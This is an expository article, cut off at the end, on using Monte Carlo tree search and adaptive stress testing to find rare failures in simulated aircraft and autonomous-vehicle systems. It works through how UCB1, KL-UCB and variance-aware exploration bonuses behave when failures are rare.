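# Exploration and exploitation in the search for rare failures: the upper-confidence bonus and progressive widening in safety testing

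## What does it mean to search a simulator for rare failures?

Engineers test many safety-critical systems, such as collision avoidance software for aircraft and the controllers of driverless cars, by running them in a simulator and looking for the rare runs that end badly. A failure may occur only once in a million runs and can take a very long time to turn up by chance, so researchers have borrowed search methods from other fields to find failures sooner. One of these is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which became well known through programs that play the board game Go. It grows a tree of possible event sequences by repeated simulation and spends more runs on the branches that look promising. An exploration bonus, taken from the mathematics of repeated gambling, steers some runs towards neglected branches. Progressive widening, taken from Go programs, limits how fast new branches appear.

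### Disturbances, failures and the cost of waiting

A test simulator contains the system under test and the environment it acts in. At each time step the environment receives a disturbance, which is a random input such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or another driver's move. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats the system and the environment as fixed, so the sequence of disturbances alone determines how a run unfolds. Each disturbance has a likelihood, which engineers set from expert knowledge or fit to recorded data.

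A failure event is whatever outcome the testers want to find. For aircraft, this is usually a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A single bad disturbance seldom causes one. In an example from a talk at JuliaCon (2025), a series of unlucky observation errors misleads a controller until two aircraft collide. The testers are therefore looking for a sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

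Most methods in this field treat the system as a black box, feeding in disturbances and observing what comes out. Formal verification, the main alternative, works from a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but it has difficulty with large systems. Black-box search can handle large systems, but finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

The simplest black-box method is direct Monte Carlo, which draws disturbances from their natural distribution, runs the simulator and counts failures. If each run fails with probability p, the first failure comes on run n with probability (1 − p)^(n−1)·p. In the MIT lecture slides *Expected Time to Failure*, Meyer (2013) multiplies each n by its probability and sums the series to get an average wait of 1/p runs.

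If the failure probability p is one in a million, a tester needs a million runs on average to see the first failure, but the number varies widely. The chance of seeing no failure in a million runs is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. A tester needs about 3 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, and about 4.6 million for a 99 per cent chance. At one second per run, a million runs take about eleven and a half days on one machine.

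Simulating enough encounters to find failures is sometimes feasible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compared two collision avoidance systems on several sets of simulated encounters, the largest of which held more than 75 million. But near mid-air collisions in that set had a probability of a few in ten thousand, which is high compared with one in a million. A slow simulator or a rarer failure soon makes the method impractical, and the one failure it does find may not be especially informative.

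### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- **Falsification** finds any sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** finds, among all the sequences that end in failure, the one with the highest likelihood.
- **Failure probability estimation** works out how probable it is that a run fails at all, by whatever route.

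Suppose a system fails once in a million runs and can fail in 1,001 ways. One way has probability 2 in ten million. The other thousand have probability 8 in ten billion each, or 8 in ten million together. Falsification needs to find only one of the 1,001, while most-likely failure analysis has to find the first. That failure makes up only a fifth of the total risk, so engineers who fixed it alone would reduce the failure rate from 10 to 8 in ten million. Only the third task, estimating the total failure probability p, yields the figure of one in a million. It also takes the most computation. Direct Monte Carlo needs roughly 100/p runs, here a hundred million, to estimate p to within about 10 per cent.

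Likelihood matters in the search because, in many settings, testers already know that the system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that crash, so designers learn little from finding it. A search that favors likely disturbances has a better chance of finding failures that matter in service.

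*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) argues that falsification methods, in which it includes the search for the most likely failure, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the third task should be the primary one, because a method that maps the whole distribution of failures will also find individual failures and can then pick out the most likely. That is right, but finding the most likely failure does not tell us how often the system fails.

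The likelihood that a simulator reports for a failure path is a probability density, because wind speeds and sensor errors vary continuously and any exact sequence of them has probability zero. Densities can rank two failure paths of the same kind, but they don't give the fraction of flights in which either would occur.

### From slot machines to search trees

Tree search builds on a simpler problem called the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, known as arms. Each arm has its own unknown distribution of payouts, and the gambler sees only the payout of the arm just played. Playing the arm with the best average so far is called exploitation, and trying another in case it is better is called exploration. A gambler who exploits too much may settle on a poor arm after an unlucky start, while exploring too much wastes money on arms already known to be bad. Regret is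 the gambler's loss compared with having played the best arm every time.

UCB1, a well-known rule for this problem, scores each arm by adding an exploration bonus to its average reward, then plays the arm with the highest score. An arm's bonus grows while it isn't played. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied the rule at every node of a search tree, creating the version of MCTS known as UCT. Rémi Coulom published a tree search for Go the same year. According to Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, MCTS took Go programs from average to advanced amateur level.

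In a safety test, each node of the tree stands for the disturbances applied so far, and each branch adds one more. Every run of the simulator has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm follows existing branches downwards and at each node takes the one with the best score.
2. **Expansion.** At some point it tries a disturbance that the tree does not yet contain and adds a node for it.
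3. **Rollout.** From the new node onwards it draws disturbances at random until the run ends.
4. **Backup.** It uses the result of the run to update the visit count and the average of every node on the path.

In a toy encounter between two aircraft, every disturbance is an upward gust, a downward gust or calm air. The reward of a run is minus the closest distance between the aircraft, in hundreds of feet, so a reward of −3 means they passed 300 feet apart. After ten runs, the average reward at the root is −9. The six runs that began with an upward gust average −7, and the four that began with a downward gust average −12.

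On the eleventh run, the "up" branch has the better average and the "down" branch has the larger bonus. Suppose "up" still has the higher total. The tree already contains "up, up" and "up, down" below it, and the algorithm now adds "up, calm". The rollout draws the remaining gusts at random, and one aircraft passes 300 feet above the other. This is closer than the average run on any branch so far, but it is not a near mid-air collision.

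| Gusts so far | Runs before | Average before | Runs after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (root) | 10 | −9.0 | 11 | −8.5 |
| up | 6 | −7.0 | 7 | −6.4 |
| up, up | 3 | −5.0 | 3 | −5.0 |
| up, down | 2 | −8.0 | 2 | −8.0 |
| up, calm | none | none | 1 | −3.0 |
| down | 4 | −12.0 | 4 | −12.0 |

(The six earlier "up" runs include the one that created the node, which is why the two branches below it account for only five.)

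With three kinds of gust, every node soon has all its branches. But real disturbances are continuous, so a new random draw will almost never repeat an old one. If every visit added a new branch, the tree would fill with nodes visited only once, and no average would converge. Progressive widening prevents this by capping the number of branches at a node based on how often the search has visited it, so most visits return to disturbances already in the tree.

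### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, turned MCTS on the second of the three goals, the most likely path to a failure. In adaptive stress testing (AST) the search plays the part of an adversary that chooses the disturbances. With x₀, x₁ and so on for the disturbances, s₀, s₁ and so on for the states of the simulator, and T for the final step, the objective is to

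maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)), subject to s_T being a failure.

The search begins from a given starting state. In their aircraft experiments, Lee and colleagues drew the initial positions, speeds and headings once and held them fixed for the whole search. The disturbances were the pilots' random manoeuvres. The "most likely failure" in these experiments is therefore the most likely one from that starting state.

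MCTS maximises rewards and has no means of handling a constraint directly, so the constraint has to become part of the reward. Lee and colleagues use three parts:

- a run that ends in failure earns a fixed event reward, R_E, which is zero or more;
- a run that ends without failure earns −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure chosen by the user of how close the run came to failing;
- every step before the end earns log p(x | s), the logarithm of the likelihood of the disturbance at that step.

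The reward uses the logarithm of each disturbance's likelihood because tree search adds rewards, while likelihoods have to be multiplied. Two disturbances with likelihoods 0.1 and 0.01 have a joint likelihood of 0.001. Their logarithms, −2.3 and −4.6, sum to −6.9, which is the logarithm of 0.001. Since the logarithm always increases, the path with the largest sum also has the largest product. (The article attributes this step to the logarithm's convexity, but the logarithm is concave, and the step only requires that it increases.) The method doesn't discount later rewards, because late disturbances would then count for less than early ones and the sum would no longer equal the logarithm of the product.

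This argument settles only the ranking among paths that end in failure. Whether a failure outranks a safe run depends on the other two terms. A failing path beats a safe one only if R_E + d is larger than the gap between their log-likelihoods. If the safe path is a billion times as likely, the gap is about 20.7. If the safe run missed by 150 feet and d is in feet, the failing path ranks higher even with R_E set to zero. If d is in kilometres, the same miss is only about 0.05, and the optimum may be an ordinary, safe flight unless R_E makes up the difference. Lee and colleagues say only that the difference between R_E and −d must be "sufficiently large", and leave the values to the user.

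All failures earn the same R_E, however severe. Once the search has found one, it uses its remaining effort to look for a more likely one. Many falsification tools instead minimise robustness, a score for the margin by which a run satisfies the safety requirement, so they look for the worst violation rather than the most probable one.

### Simulators that hide their state

Ordinary tree search has to return to nodes it has already visited, which normally requires access to the simulator's state at those nodes. The FAA supplied its prototype collision avoidance system, ACAS X, as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state. The state of a large simulator is often hard to access too, because it is spread across many separate components.

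Lee and colleagues work around this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. The seed, the number that starts the generator, determines the simulator's random draws. At each step, the search therefore chooses a seed instead of a disturbance, and the simulator uses the seed to draw the disturbance internally. The simulator needs only three controls: reset to the start, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run is over. Each step returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

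A node in this tree is a list of seeds. To return to node [17, 402], the algorithm resets the simulator and plays seed 17 and then seed 402, which reproduces the same disturbances and so the same hidden state. The replay adds no computing time because every iteration runs from start to end anyway. Total computing time grows in proportion to the number of iterations.

The four steps carry over with few changes. At each node, the algorithm draws a new seed if the widening limit allows it, and otherwise takes the existing seed with the highest average plus bonus. Progressive widening is needed because there are far more seeds than the search could try. Each seed leads to exactly one next state, so the limit needs to apply only to seeds, not to the states that follow. In rollouts, the algorithm draws every seed uniformly at random, which produces disturbances in their natural proportions. Each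 rollout is therefore direct Monte Carlo starting from a state reached by the tree search.

Seeds with similar numbers don't produce similar disturbances. Seed 17 may give a strong gust from the left and seed 18 a light one from the right, so the search cannot adjust a seed to make a promising disturbance slightly stronger. More open simulators can avoid this problem. AdaStress, an AST package documented on JuliaHub, also accepts "gray-box" simulators, in which the solver samples the random variables itself and passes the values back.

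Failure search had to abandon the game-playing practice of choosing one move at a time. A Go program needs a single good move each turn. As Świechowski and colleagues describe, MCTS can stop at any moment and return the action with the best average result. After the opponent replies, the program searches again from the new position, so it needs the deeper parts of the tree only to evaluate that one move.

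Testers need the whole path, from the first disturbance to the failure, so that they can replay it and study what went wrong. The tree does not store the whole path, because it leaves out the steps taken during a rollout. In the toy encounter, the run that came within 300 feet gave the node for "up, calm" an average of −3, but the later gusts came from the rollout and were not saved. If the next run through that node scores −11, the average drops to −7 and the node no longer shows that a run came close. Lee and colleagues expect the best path of a search to come from a rollout in most cases, so their algorithm separately records the highest total reward seen in any run and the seed sequence that produced it, and returns that sequence at the end. Programs that solve one-player puzzles keep a similar record for the same reason.

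For very long runs, Corso and colleagues mention a compromise closer to game play, in which the search commits to the best next disturbance and starts again from there. Either variant may return a path with no failure. The testers then cannot tell whether no failure was reachable from that start or the search missed it, and the chance of missing one depends a good deal on how the search allocates its runs. Recording the best path does not change this allocation, because the search still chooses the next branch using averages and the exploration bonus, as in Go.

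## How does the exploration bonus work, and what goes wrong when failures are rare?

An average over a few runs can be far from the true value, and the exploration bonus allows for that error. UCB1 makes the bonus large enough for any rewards within a known range, however erratic they are. If a failure gets a reward of 1 and every other run gets 0, rewards vary much less than in this worst case when failures are rare, because nearly every run gets 0. The bonus is then far too large, and it can hide the differences between branches that the search needs to find.

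### From Hoeffding's inequality to a score

Suppose an arm pays rewards between 0 and 1 with a true mean of μ, and a gambler has pulled it s times. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of those s rewards is too high by a or more:

P(average ≥ μ + a) ≤ exp(−2·s·a²)

After 100 pulls, the chance that the average is at least 0.1 too high is at most 14 per cent, and the chance that it is at least 0.2 too high is at most 0.03 per cent. The same limits apply to averages that are too low.

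Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, used the inequality in reverse. They fixed the probability of an error at t⁻⁴, where t is the total number of pulls so far on all arms, and solved for the size of the error:

exp(−2·s·a²) = t⁻⁴, so 2·s·a² = 4 ln t, so a = sqrt(2 ln t / s)

This a is UCB1's exploration bonus, which is the general formula c·sqrt(ln N / n) with c = √2 for rewards between 0 and 1. An arm's score is its average plus a, and the true mean exceeds that score with probability at most t⁻⁴. The bonus falls when the gambler pulls the arm and rises slowly, through ln t, when the gambler pulls others.

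The regret bound follows from asking when UCB1 can pull the wrong arm. Let Δ be the gap between the true means of the best arm and some worse arm. UCB1 pulls the worse arm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's bonus is more than half of Δ.

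The first two are the errors that Hoeffding's inequality makes unlikely. Summed over all times and all possible numbers of pulls, they add at most π²/3, or about 3.3, expected pulls. The third condition stops holding once the gambler has pulled the worse arm 8 ln n / Δ² times, where n is the total number of pulls planned. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is therefore at most

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

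Each of those pulls reduces the expected reward by Δ. Multiplying the bound on the number of pulls by Δ and summing over the worse arms gives the bound on regret, whose main term is the sum of 8 ln n / Δ.

The bound holds after any number of pulls, and the gambler needs to know only the range of the arms' rewards. Regret grows with the logarithm of n, and Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no strategy can make it grow more slowly in the long run. But the bound has Δ² in the denominator, and in failure search Δ can be tiny, which makes the bound very large.

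### The same rule at every node

At a node that the search has visited N times, UCT takes the branch with the highest value of

average reward of the branch + c·sqrt(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has taken that branch. The reward is the total from that node to the end of the run. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, point out that an untried branch has an infinite bonus, since n is zero. In AST, the search therefore runs every new seed as soon as progressive widening admits it.

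A branch's average reward drifts, unlike a slot machine's, because it depends on choices further down the tree, and those choices change as the search learns. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, allowed for the drift with a bonus of 2·C_p·sqrt(ln t / s), where the constant C_p is large enough to cover it. In a tree one step deep there is no drift, so C_p is 1/√2 and the bonus is the same as UCB1's.

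For deeper trees, their main convergence theorem assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the bonus by the number of steps, D, because the total reward can reach D. With 50 steps, c is about 71.

In their experiments on random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári replaced the square root in the bonus with the power (D + d)/(2D + d), where d is the node's depth and D is the estimated number of steps remaining. The power is one half at the root of the tree and increases with depth, so the bonus falls faster with repeated visits at deeper nodes. They justified this by noting that values settle faster in deterministic problems. An AST simulator driven by seeds is also deterministic, but Lee and colleagues use the plain square root, with the same value of c at every depth.

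### The constant has to match the rewards

If rewards lie between a and b instead of 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality still holds once every error is multiplied by b − a. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025) explain in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* that c has to be multiplied by the same factor. If c is much larger than the average rewards, the bonus determines every choice and the search visits all branches about equally. If c is much smaller, the search greedily follows whichever branch has the best average so far.

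Even a change of units can alter the search. In the toy encounter between two aircraft, six runs that began with an upward gust had an average reward of −7, and four that began with a downward gust averaged −12, in hundreds of feet. With c = √2, the bonuses are 0.88 and 1.07, so "up" scores −6.1 and "down" scores −10.9, and the next run starts with an upward gust. If the same rewards are measured in kilometres, the averages become −0.21 and −0.37 while c and the bonuses stay the same. "Up" then scores 0.66 and "down" scores 0.71, so the next run starts with a downward gust.

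Schmöcker and colleagues compared ways of setting c automatically on a collection of planning problems and two-player games, basing each result on at least 2,000 runs. Fixed constants did poorly across problems with different reward scales. The best method set c to twice the standard deviation of the average rewards of all branches in the tree, so the choice of reward units doesn't matter. They also tried the difference between the highest and lowest averages, which is sensitive to outliers. A branch that leads to a rare failure may well be an outlier.

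Even if the tester knows the range of rewards for the whole tree, that range may be wrong for parts of it. Wissow and Asai (2023), in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning*, studied searches that use the estimated distance to a goal as the reward. UCB1 requires a known range that all the arms at a node share, but distance estimates have no such range, and their spread differs widely between subtrees. An earlier fix rescaled the rewards at each node using the highest and lowest averages among its branches. Wissow and Asai expected this to cause too much exploration, because the combined range of all the branches is wider than the range of any one of them. The miss distance in AST is a similar reward, since it may vary by thousands of feet below one branch and hardly at all below another.

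### Two arms that seldom fail

Suppose a tester can start each run with one of two disturbances. The system fails with probability 0.001 after the first (the risky arm) and 0.0001 after the second (the safe arm). The reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the tester wants the risky arm. The tester can do at most a million runs.

The gap Δ is 0.0009 and ln n is 13.8. Auer and colleagues' bound limits UCB1 to 8 × 13.8 / 0.00000081 pulls of the safe arm, or about 136 million. The bound is true, but it doesn't restrict a search with only a million runs. In *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, Garivier and Cappé (2011) proved a sharper bound for a version of the rule with half the bonus. Its main term is ln n / (2Δ²), which is 8.5 million here, and they note that the factor of one half cannot be improved.

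A loose bound doesn't prove that the rule performs badly, so we need to calculate the bonus itself. After half a million pulls of each arm, UCB1's bonus is sqrt(2 × 13.8 / 500,000), or about 0.0074, which is still eight times the gap between the arms' failure rates. By then the risky arm has failed about 500 times and the safe arm about 50. Those counts make it clear which arm fails more often, yet UCB1 still chooses mainly by how many times each arm has been pulled.

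Setting the two scores equal shows that UCB1 would give about 560,000 of the million runs to the risky arm and 440,000 to the safe one, and would find roughly 600 failures. Alternating strictly between the arms would find 550, and pulling only the risky arm would find 1,000.

### Why variance matters

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, which has a variance of 0.25. An arm that pays 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which for the risky arm is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. After half a million pulls, the typical error in the risky arm's average is about 0.000045. The gap between the arms is 20 times that error, but UCB1's bonus is more than 160 times that error.

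Garivier and Cappé's rule, KL-UCB, replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that becomes tighter when the average is close to 0 or 1. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For two arms that pay 1 with probabilities p and q, the divergence is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If an arm's true rate is q, the chance that s pulls give an average of p or lower, for p below q, is at most exp(−s·d(p, q)). The score of an arm is the largest q for which s·d(average, q) is no more than ln t. In other words, it is the highest failure rate that the results so far do not effectively rule out. (The proof adds 3 ln ln t to the limit, but Garivier and Cappé recommend leaving that out in practice.)

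Replacing d(p, q) with 2(p − q)² turns this rule into ordinary UCB with the smaller bonus. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes UCB as the special case that uses the divergence between normal distributions. The expression 2(p − q)² is that divergence when both distributions have variance 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss, so UCB treats every arm as if its results varied that much.

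For the two arms, d(0.0001, 0.001) is about 0.00067. KL-UCB's bound on pulls of the safe arm is ln n / 0.00067, or roughly 21,000, plus terms that grow more slowly. Without those terms, about 98 per cent of the runs would go to the risky arm. The lower bound of Lai and Robbins has the same leading term, so no strategy can do better in the long run.

KL-UCB's advantage over UCB depends heavily on how rare the payouts are. Garivier and Cappé first tested KL-UCB on two arms that paid 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. In theory, UCB pulls the worse arm only about twice as often as KL-UCB in this case. The difference was larger when they used ten arms with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. With two arms at 0.001 and 0.0001, UCB would in theory pull the worse arm about 400 times as often as KL-UCB.

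KL-UCB and UCB1 differ most clearly on an arm that has never failed. After s safe runs on that arm, out of t runs in total, KL-UCB's score is about ln t / s, while UCB1's is sqrt(2 ln t / s). With s = 10,000 and t = 20,000, KL-UCB's score is 0.001 and UCB1's is 0.045. An arm with a failure rate of 4.5 per cent would have failed about 450 times in those 10,000 runs.

Other rules estimate each arm's variance from its own rewards. Auer and colleagues proposed UCB1-Tuned, which replaces the worst-case variance with the measured variance plus an allowance of sqrt(2 ln t / s) for error in the measurement. It beat UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, analysed a related rule, UCB-V. Its bonus comes from Bernstein's inequality,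 which takes variance into account, and for rewards between 0 and 1 it is

σ·sqrt(2 ln t / s) + 3 ln t / s

where σ is the measured standard deviation. The second term protects against a σ that is too low because the arm's rare rewards have not yet turned up.

For each formula, the table shows the number of pulls after which the safe arm's score drops below the risky arm's true failure rate of 0.001. The calculation uses the two arms' true failure rates and holds ln t at 13.8.

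| Rule | Pulls of the safe arm |
|---|---|
| UCB1 | 34 million |
| UCB1-Tuned | 200,000 |
| UCB-V | 60,000 |
| KL-UCB | 21,000 |

UCB1-Tuned does so much worse than KL-UCB because its allowance for error in the variance, about 0.012 at that point, is over a hundred times the safe arm's true variance of 0.0001. In UCB-V, the protective second term makes up about three quarters of the bonus. Garivier and Cappé saw signs of both weaknesses in simulation. UCB1-Tuned lost much of its advantage when rewards were low, and the second term worsened UCB-V's performance over moderate numbers of pulls. They also found UCB1-Tuned risky because it occasionally kept choosing the wrong arm for a very long time.

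KL-UCB is not the obvious choice for AST, because its large advantage depends on averages very close to the edge of the range, as they are when a rare failure scores 1 and a safe run scores 0. An AST reward mixes miss distance with log-likelihood, and its average usually lies well inside its range. In a third experiment, Garivier and Cappé used continuous rewards between 0 and 10 with far less variance than rewards of only 0 or 10 would have. Plain KL-UCB was clearly suboptimal, and UCB1-Tuned did much better. A rule that measures variance, as UCB1-Tuned does, therefore seems better suited to a reward based on miss distance.

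Such rules also work in tree search. Wissow and Asai's rule, UCB1-Normal2, uses a bonus of σ·sqrt(2 ln T), where σ is the measured standard deviation of a branch's rewards and T is the total number of trials. The range of rewards need not be known in advance. In their planning problems it outperformed UCB1, UCB-V and a standard greedy search. But with rewards of 0 and 1, σ is zero for a branch where no failure has yet been found, so that branch would get no bonus. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) combined UCB-V with the kind of search used in the game-playing program AlphaZero, where a neural network suggests promising moves. The new rules matched or beat the standard ones on a range of benchmarks, and the change took three lines of code beyond storing the variance.

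### A catastrophe in a two-armed bandit

In *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017) tested how rare, extreme rewards affect UCB1 in planning, where the aim is to avoid the catastrophe. In their basic experiment, the first arm usually gives a penalty of about 30 and the second about 70, with some random variation. Either arm may instead cause a catastrophe with a penalty of 1,000.

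One experiment compared two values of UCB1's exploration constant c, 50 and 400, averaging the results over 1,000 simulations of 10,000 pulls each. The easy setting had no catastrophes, while in the hard setting each arm had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe on every pull. Setting c to 50 worked well in the easy setting but badly in the hard one, and the reverse was true for 400. In the hard setting, UCB1 with c = 50 chose the better arm only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random.

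Catastrophes make the two arms harder to tell apart mainly because they make each reward much noisier. The standard deviation of a single reward rises from 10 or less to nearly 300. The gap between the means shrinks only from 40 to 36, since the arms have means of −30 and −70 without catastrophes and −127 and −163 with them.

Suppose the better arm produces a catastrophe on its second pull. Its average is then about −515, while the other arm's average settles near −163. With c = 50, UCB1 in practice never returns to the better arm, because the bonus of an arm pulled twice would make up the difference of about 350 only after more than e⁹⁹ total pulls. With c = 400, UCB1 tries the arm again within a few dozen pulls. In the easy setting, though, c = 400 wastes pulls on an arm that a few tries have already shown to be worse.

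Kim and colleagues chose both constants by experiment, and each is roughly 30 per cent of the value that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The required c is about 1,400 in the hard setting, where rewards span about 990, and about 156 in the easy setting, where they span about 110.

They then tried two rules for testers who don't know which setting they are in. The first, Adaptive UCB (A-UCB), keeps two copies of UCB1, one for each constant, and treats the choice between them as a separate bandit problem. Before every pull, it draws a plausible mean reward for each copy based on that copy's record, then pulls the arm selected by the copy with the higher draw.

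The second rule builds on Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm from the rewards seen so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Kim and colleagues model each arm's rewards as a mixture of two bell curves, one for ordinary rewards and one for catastrophes. The rule draws a mean for each curve and a probability of catastrophe, then combines them into an expected reward. A single catastrophe then changes the estimated probability of catastrophe without distorting the estimate of ordinary rewards. However, the initial settings build in a good deal of knowledge, since they center the catastrophe curve at exactly −1,000.

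Kim and colleagues next varied the arms' ordinary mean rewards from −10 to −100 and the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 0.1, using constants of 10 and 350. A-UCB beat both UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73 per cent of the settings, and the mixture rule did so in 78 per cent. When only one arm could cause a catastrophe, UCB1 with the constant of 10 was often best, but by a small margin.

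A-UCB sometimes beat both of the copies it was choosing between. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on the first arm and none on the second, the better constant depended on when the catastrophes occurred, and A-UCB could switch constants partway through. It also beat UCB1 with a single constant optimised for those exact probabilities. No one has proved a regret bound for A-UCB.

### The same problem inside a tree

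Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with tree search. In MineField, a rover crosses a grid of 7 by 5 cells, moving only up or right, with mines hidden in about a tenth of the cells. An ordinary move carries an average penalty of between 10 and 110. When the rover enters a mined cell, the mine explodes with a probability of up to 10 per cent, and an explosion carries a penalty of 10,000. The two constants were 100 and 10,000.

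Across 100 random grids, A-UCB and the mixture rule came closest to the best possible result when there were few iterations. Every rule reached a similar level with enough iterations, except UCB1 with c = 100, which stayed far behind. A-UCB also beat UCB1 with a single optimised constant. Kim and colleagues think this is because A-UCB can use different constants at different nodes, since only some parts of the grid have mines ahead.

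The last test was closer to aviation. Five unmanned aircraft share a square of airspace about 5,000 feet wide, and one of them loses its GPS signal. The planner has to choose a new route for that aircraft. It earns 100 points for each waypoint the aircraft passes, and loses half a point per time step and 10,000 points for a near mid-air collision. The table shows each rule's return relative to the mean of all six, averaged over 100 scenarios.

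| Rule | Return relative to the mean |
|---|---|
| UCB1, c = 100 | −72% |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | −15% |
| UCB1, c = 10,000 | +17% |
| UCB1, single optimised c | +18% |
| A-UCB | +24% |
| Mixture Thompson sampling | +28% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the choice between 100 and 10,000 matters far more than any of the refinements. Adding splitting, which copies runs that come close to the rare event, improved the results of every rule tested with it.

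### From avoiding failures to seeking them

Planning aims for a low-risk route, while stress testing looks for failures, so the rare event becomes the best outcome instead of the worst. The problem of scale remains, because a large reward for failure widens the range of rewards just as a large penalty does. An exploration constant that suits nodes close to a failure will not suit the rest of the tree. A-UCB could be used in AST without modification. The mixture rule also looks suitable, because the simulator reports whether each run failed and the tester sets the event reward in advance. Kim and colleagues tested neither in AST.

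When a bandit rule overestimates an arm, it keeps pulling that arm, and the new data correct the estimate. An underestimate can last because the rule stops pulling the arm. In planning, a good arm becomes underestimated when an early pull ends in catastrophe, which happens less often when catastrophes are rarer.

In failure search, an arm's estimated value is too low until its first failure. An arm that fails on average once in a thousand pulls has a 61 per cent chance of showing no failure in its first 500, so most good arms look worthless at first. A small exploration constant is therefore riskier in failure search than in other problems, unless another part of the reward, such as the miss distance, distinguishes the promising arms.

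Planners and testers also have different goals. Kim and colleagues measured average reward, which is the right measure for a planner because every catastrophe counts against it. A tester can accept a thousand uneventful runs if another run finds a likely failure, so low regret is at best a proxy for the tester's goal.

### What c = 100 does in a published stress test

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues set c to 100 and ran 2,000 iterations of up to 50 steps each. They limited widening to 0.5·N^0.85 branches at a node visited N times. The estimates below are calculated from those settings and are not results from their article.

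After 2,000 visits, the root has about 0.5 × 2,000^0.85, or 320, seeds. They average about six visits each, and a seed with that many visits has a bonus of 100·sqrt(7.6 / 6.25), or about 110. Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one path to a near mid-air collision. The logarithm of that density is about −40, so the bonus on a single seed at the root is nearly three times the size of the entire path's log-likelihood.

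Since every seed gets a bonus, only the differences between bonuses affect the choice. If a typical seed gets 6.25 visits, a seed whose average reward is x points higher gets about 76,000 / (110 − x)² visits. A 10-point advantage therefore gives it between one and two extra visits. A 10-point difference in log-likelihood means that one path is 22,000 times as likely as another. Lee and colleagues' second example has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 12 times that of the first. That is a difference of 2.5 points, which would give the likelier path about a third of an extra visit if the two were competing in the same tree.

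Because of the bonus, the search at the root barely distinguishes a likely failure from a much less likely one. Likelihood still affects the result through the random rollouts and the separate record of the best path, which probably do more than the choice of branches to make the reported failure a likely one.

The bonus's ability to distinguish a near miss from a wide one depends on the units of d. Lee and colleagues define the miss distance as the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, but do not give its unit there. It is probably in feet, since their limits for a near mid-air collision are.

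If d is in feet, c = 100 is small. If the aircraft pass 3,000 feet apart in one run and 1,000 feet apart in another, the rewards differ by 2,000 points, and Hoeffding's inequality would require a c of at least 2,800. A seed with one visit has a bonus of about 276 at the end of the search, so if its first run is some 270 feet worse than the leading seed's average, the search never returns to it. Most of that first run is a random rollout, and a single rollout can easily be off by more than 270 feet. The search is then close to greedy, and miss distance dominates the reward, since the log-likelihood contributes the equivalent of no more than a few dozen feet.

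If d is in kilometres, the 2,000-foot difference is only 0.6 points, equivalent to less than a tenth of a visit. The search would spread its runs almost evenly over the seeds at the root, with little guidance from the miss distance.

Rescaling c along with the units would not fully solve the problem, because the units also set the balance between miss distance and log-likelihood in the reward, and changing c does not affect that balance.

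## What guides the search before it has seen a failure?

Some failures have no obvious miss distance. A program may crash without warning, for instance, and a run that ends normally doesn't show how close it came to crashing. In these cases, Lee and colleagues replace the miss distance with the same large penalty for every run without a failure, so the search has almost no way to tell good branches from bad ones until it finds its first failure.

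### When all safe runs earn the same reward

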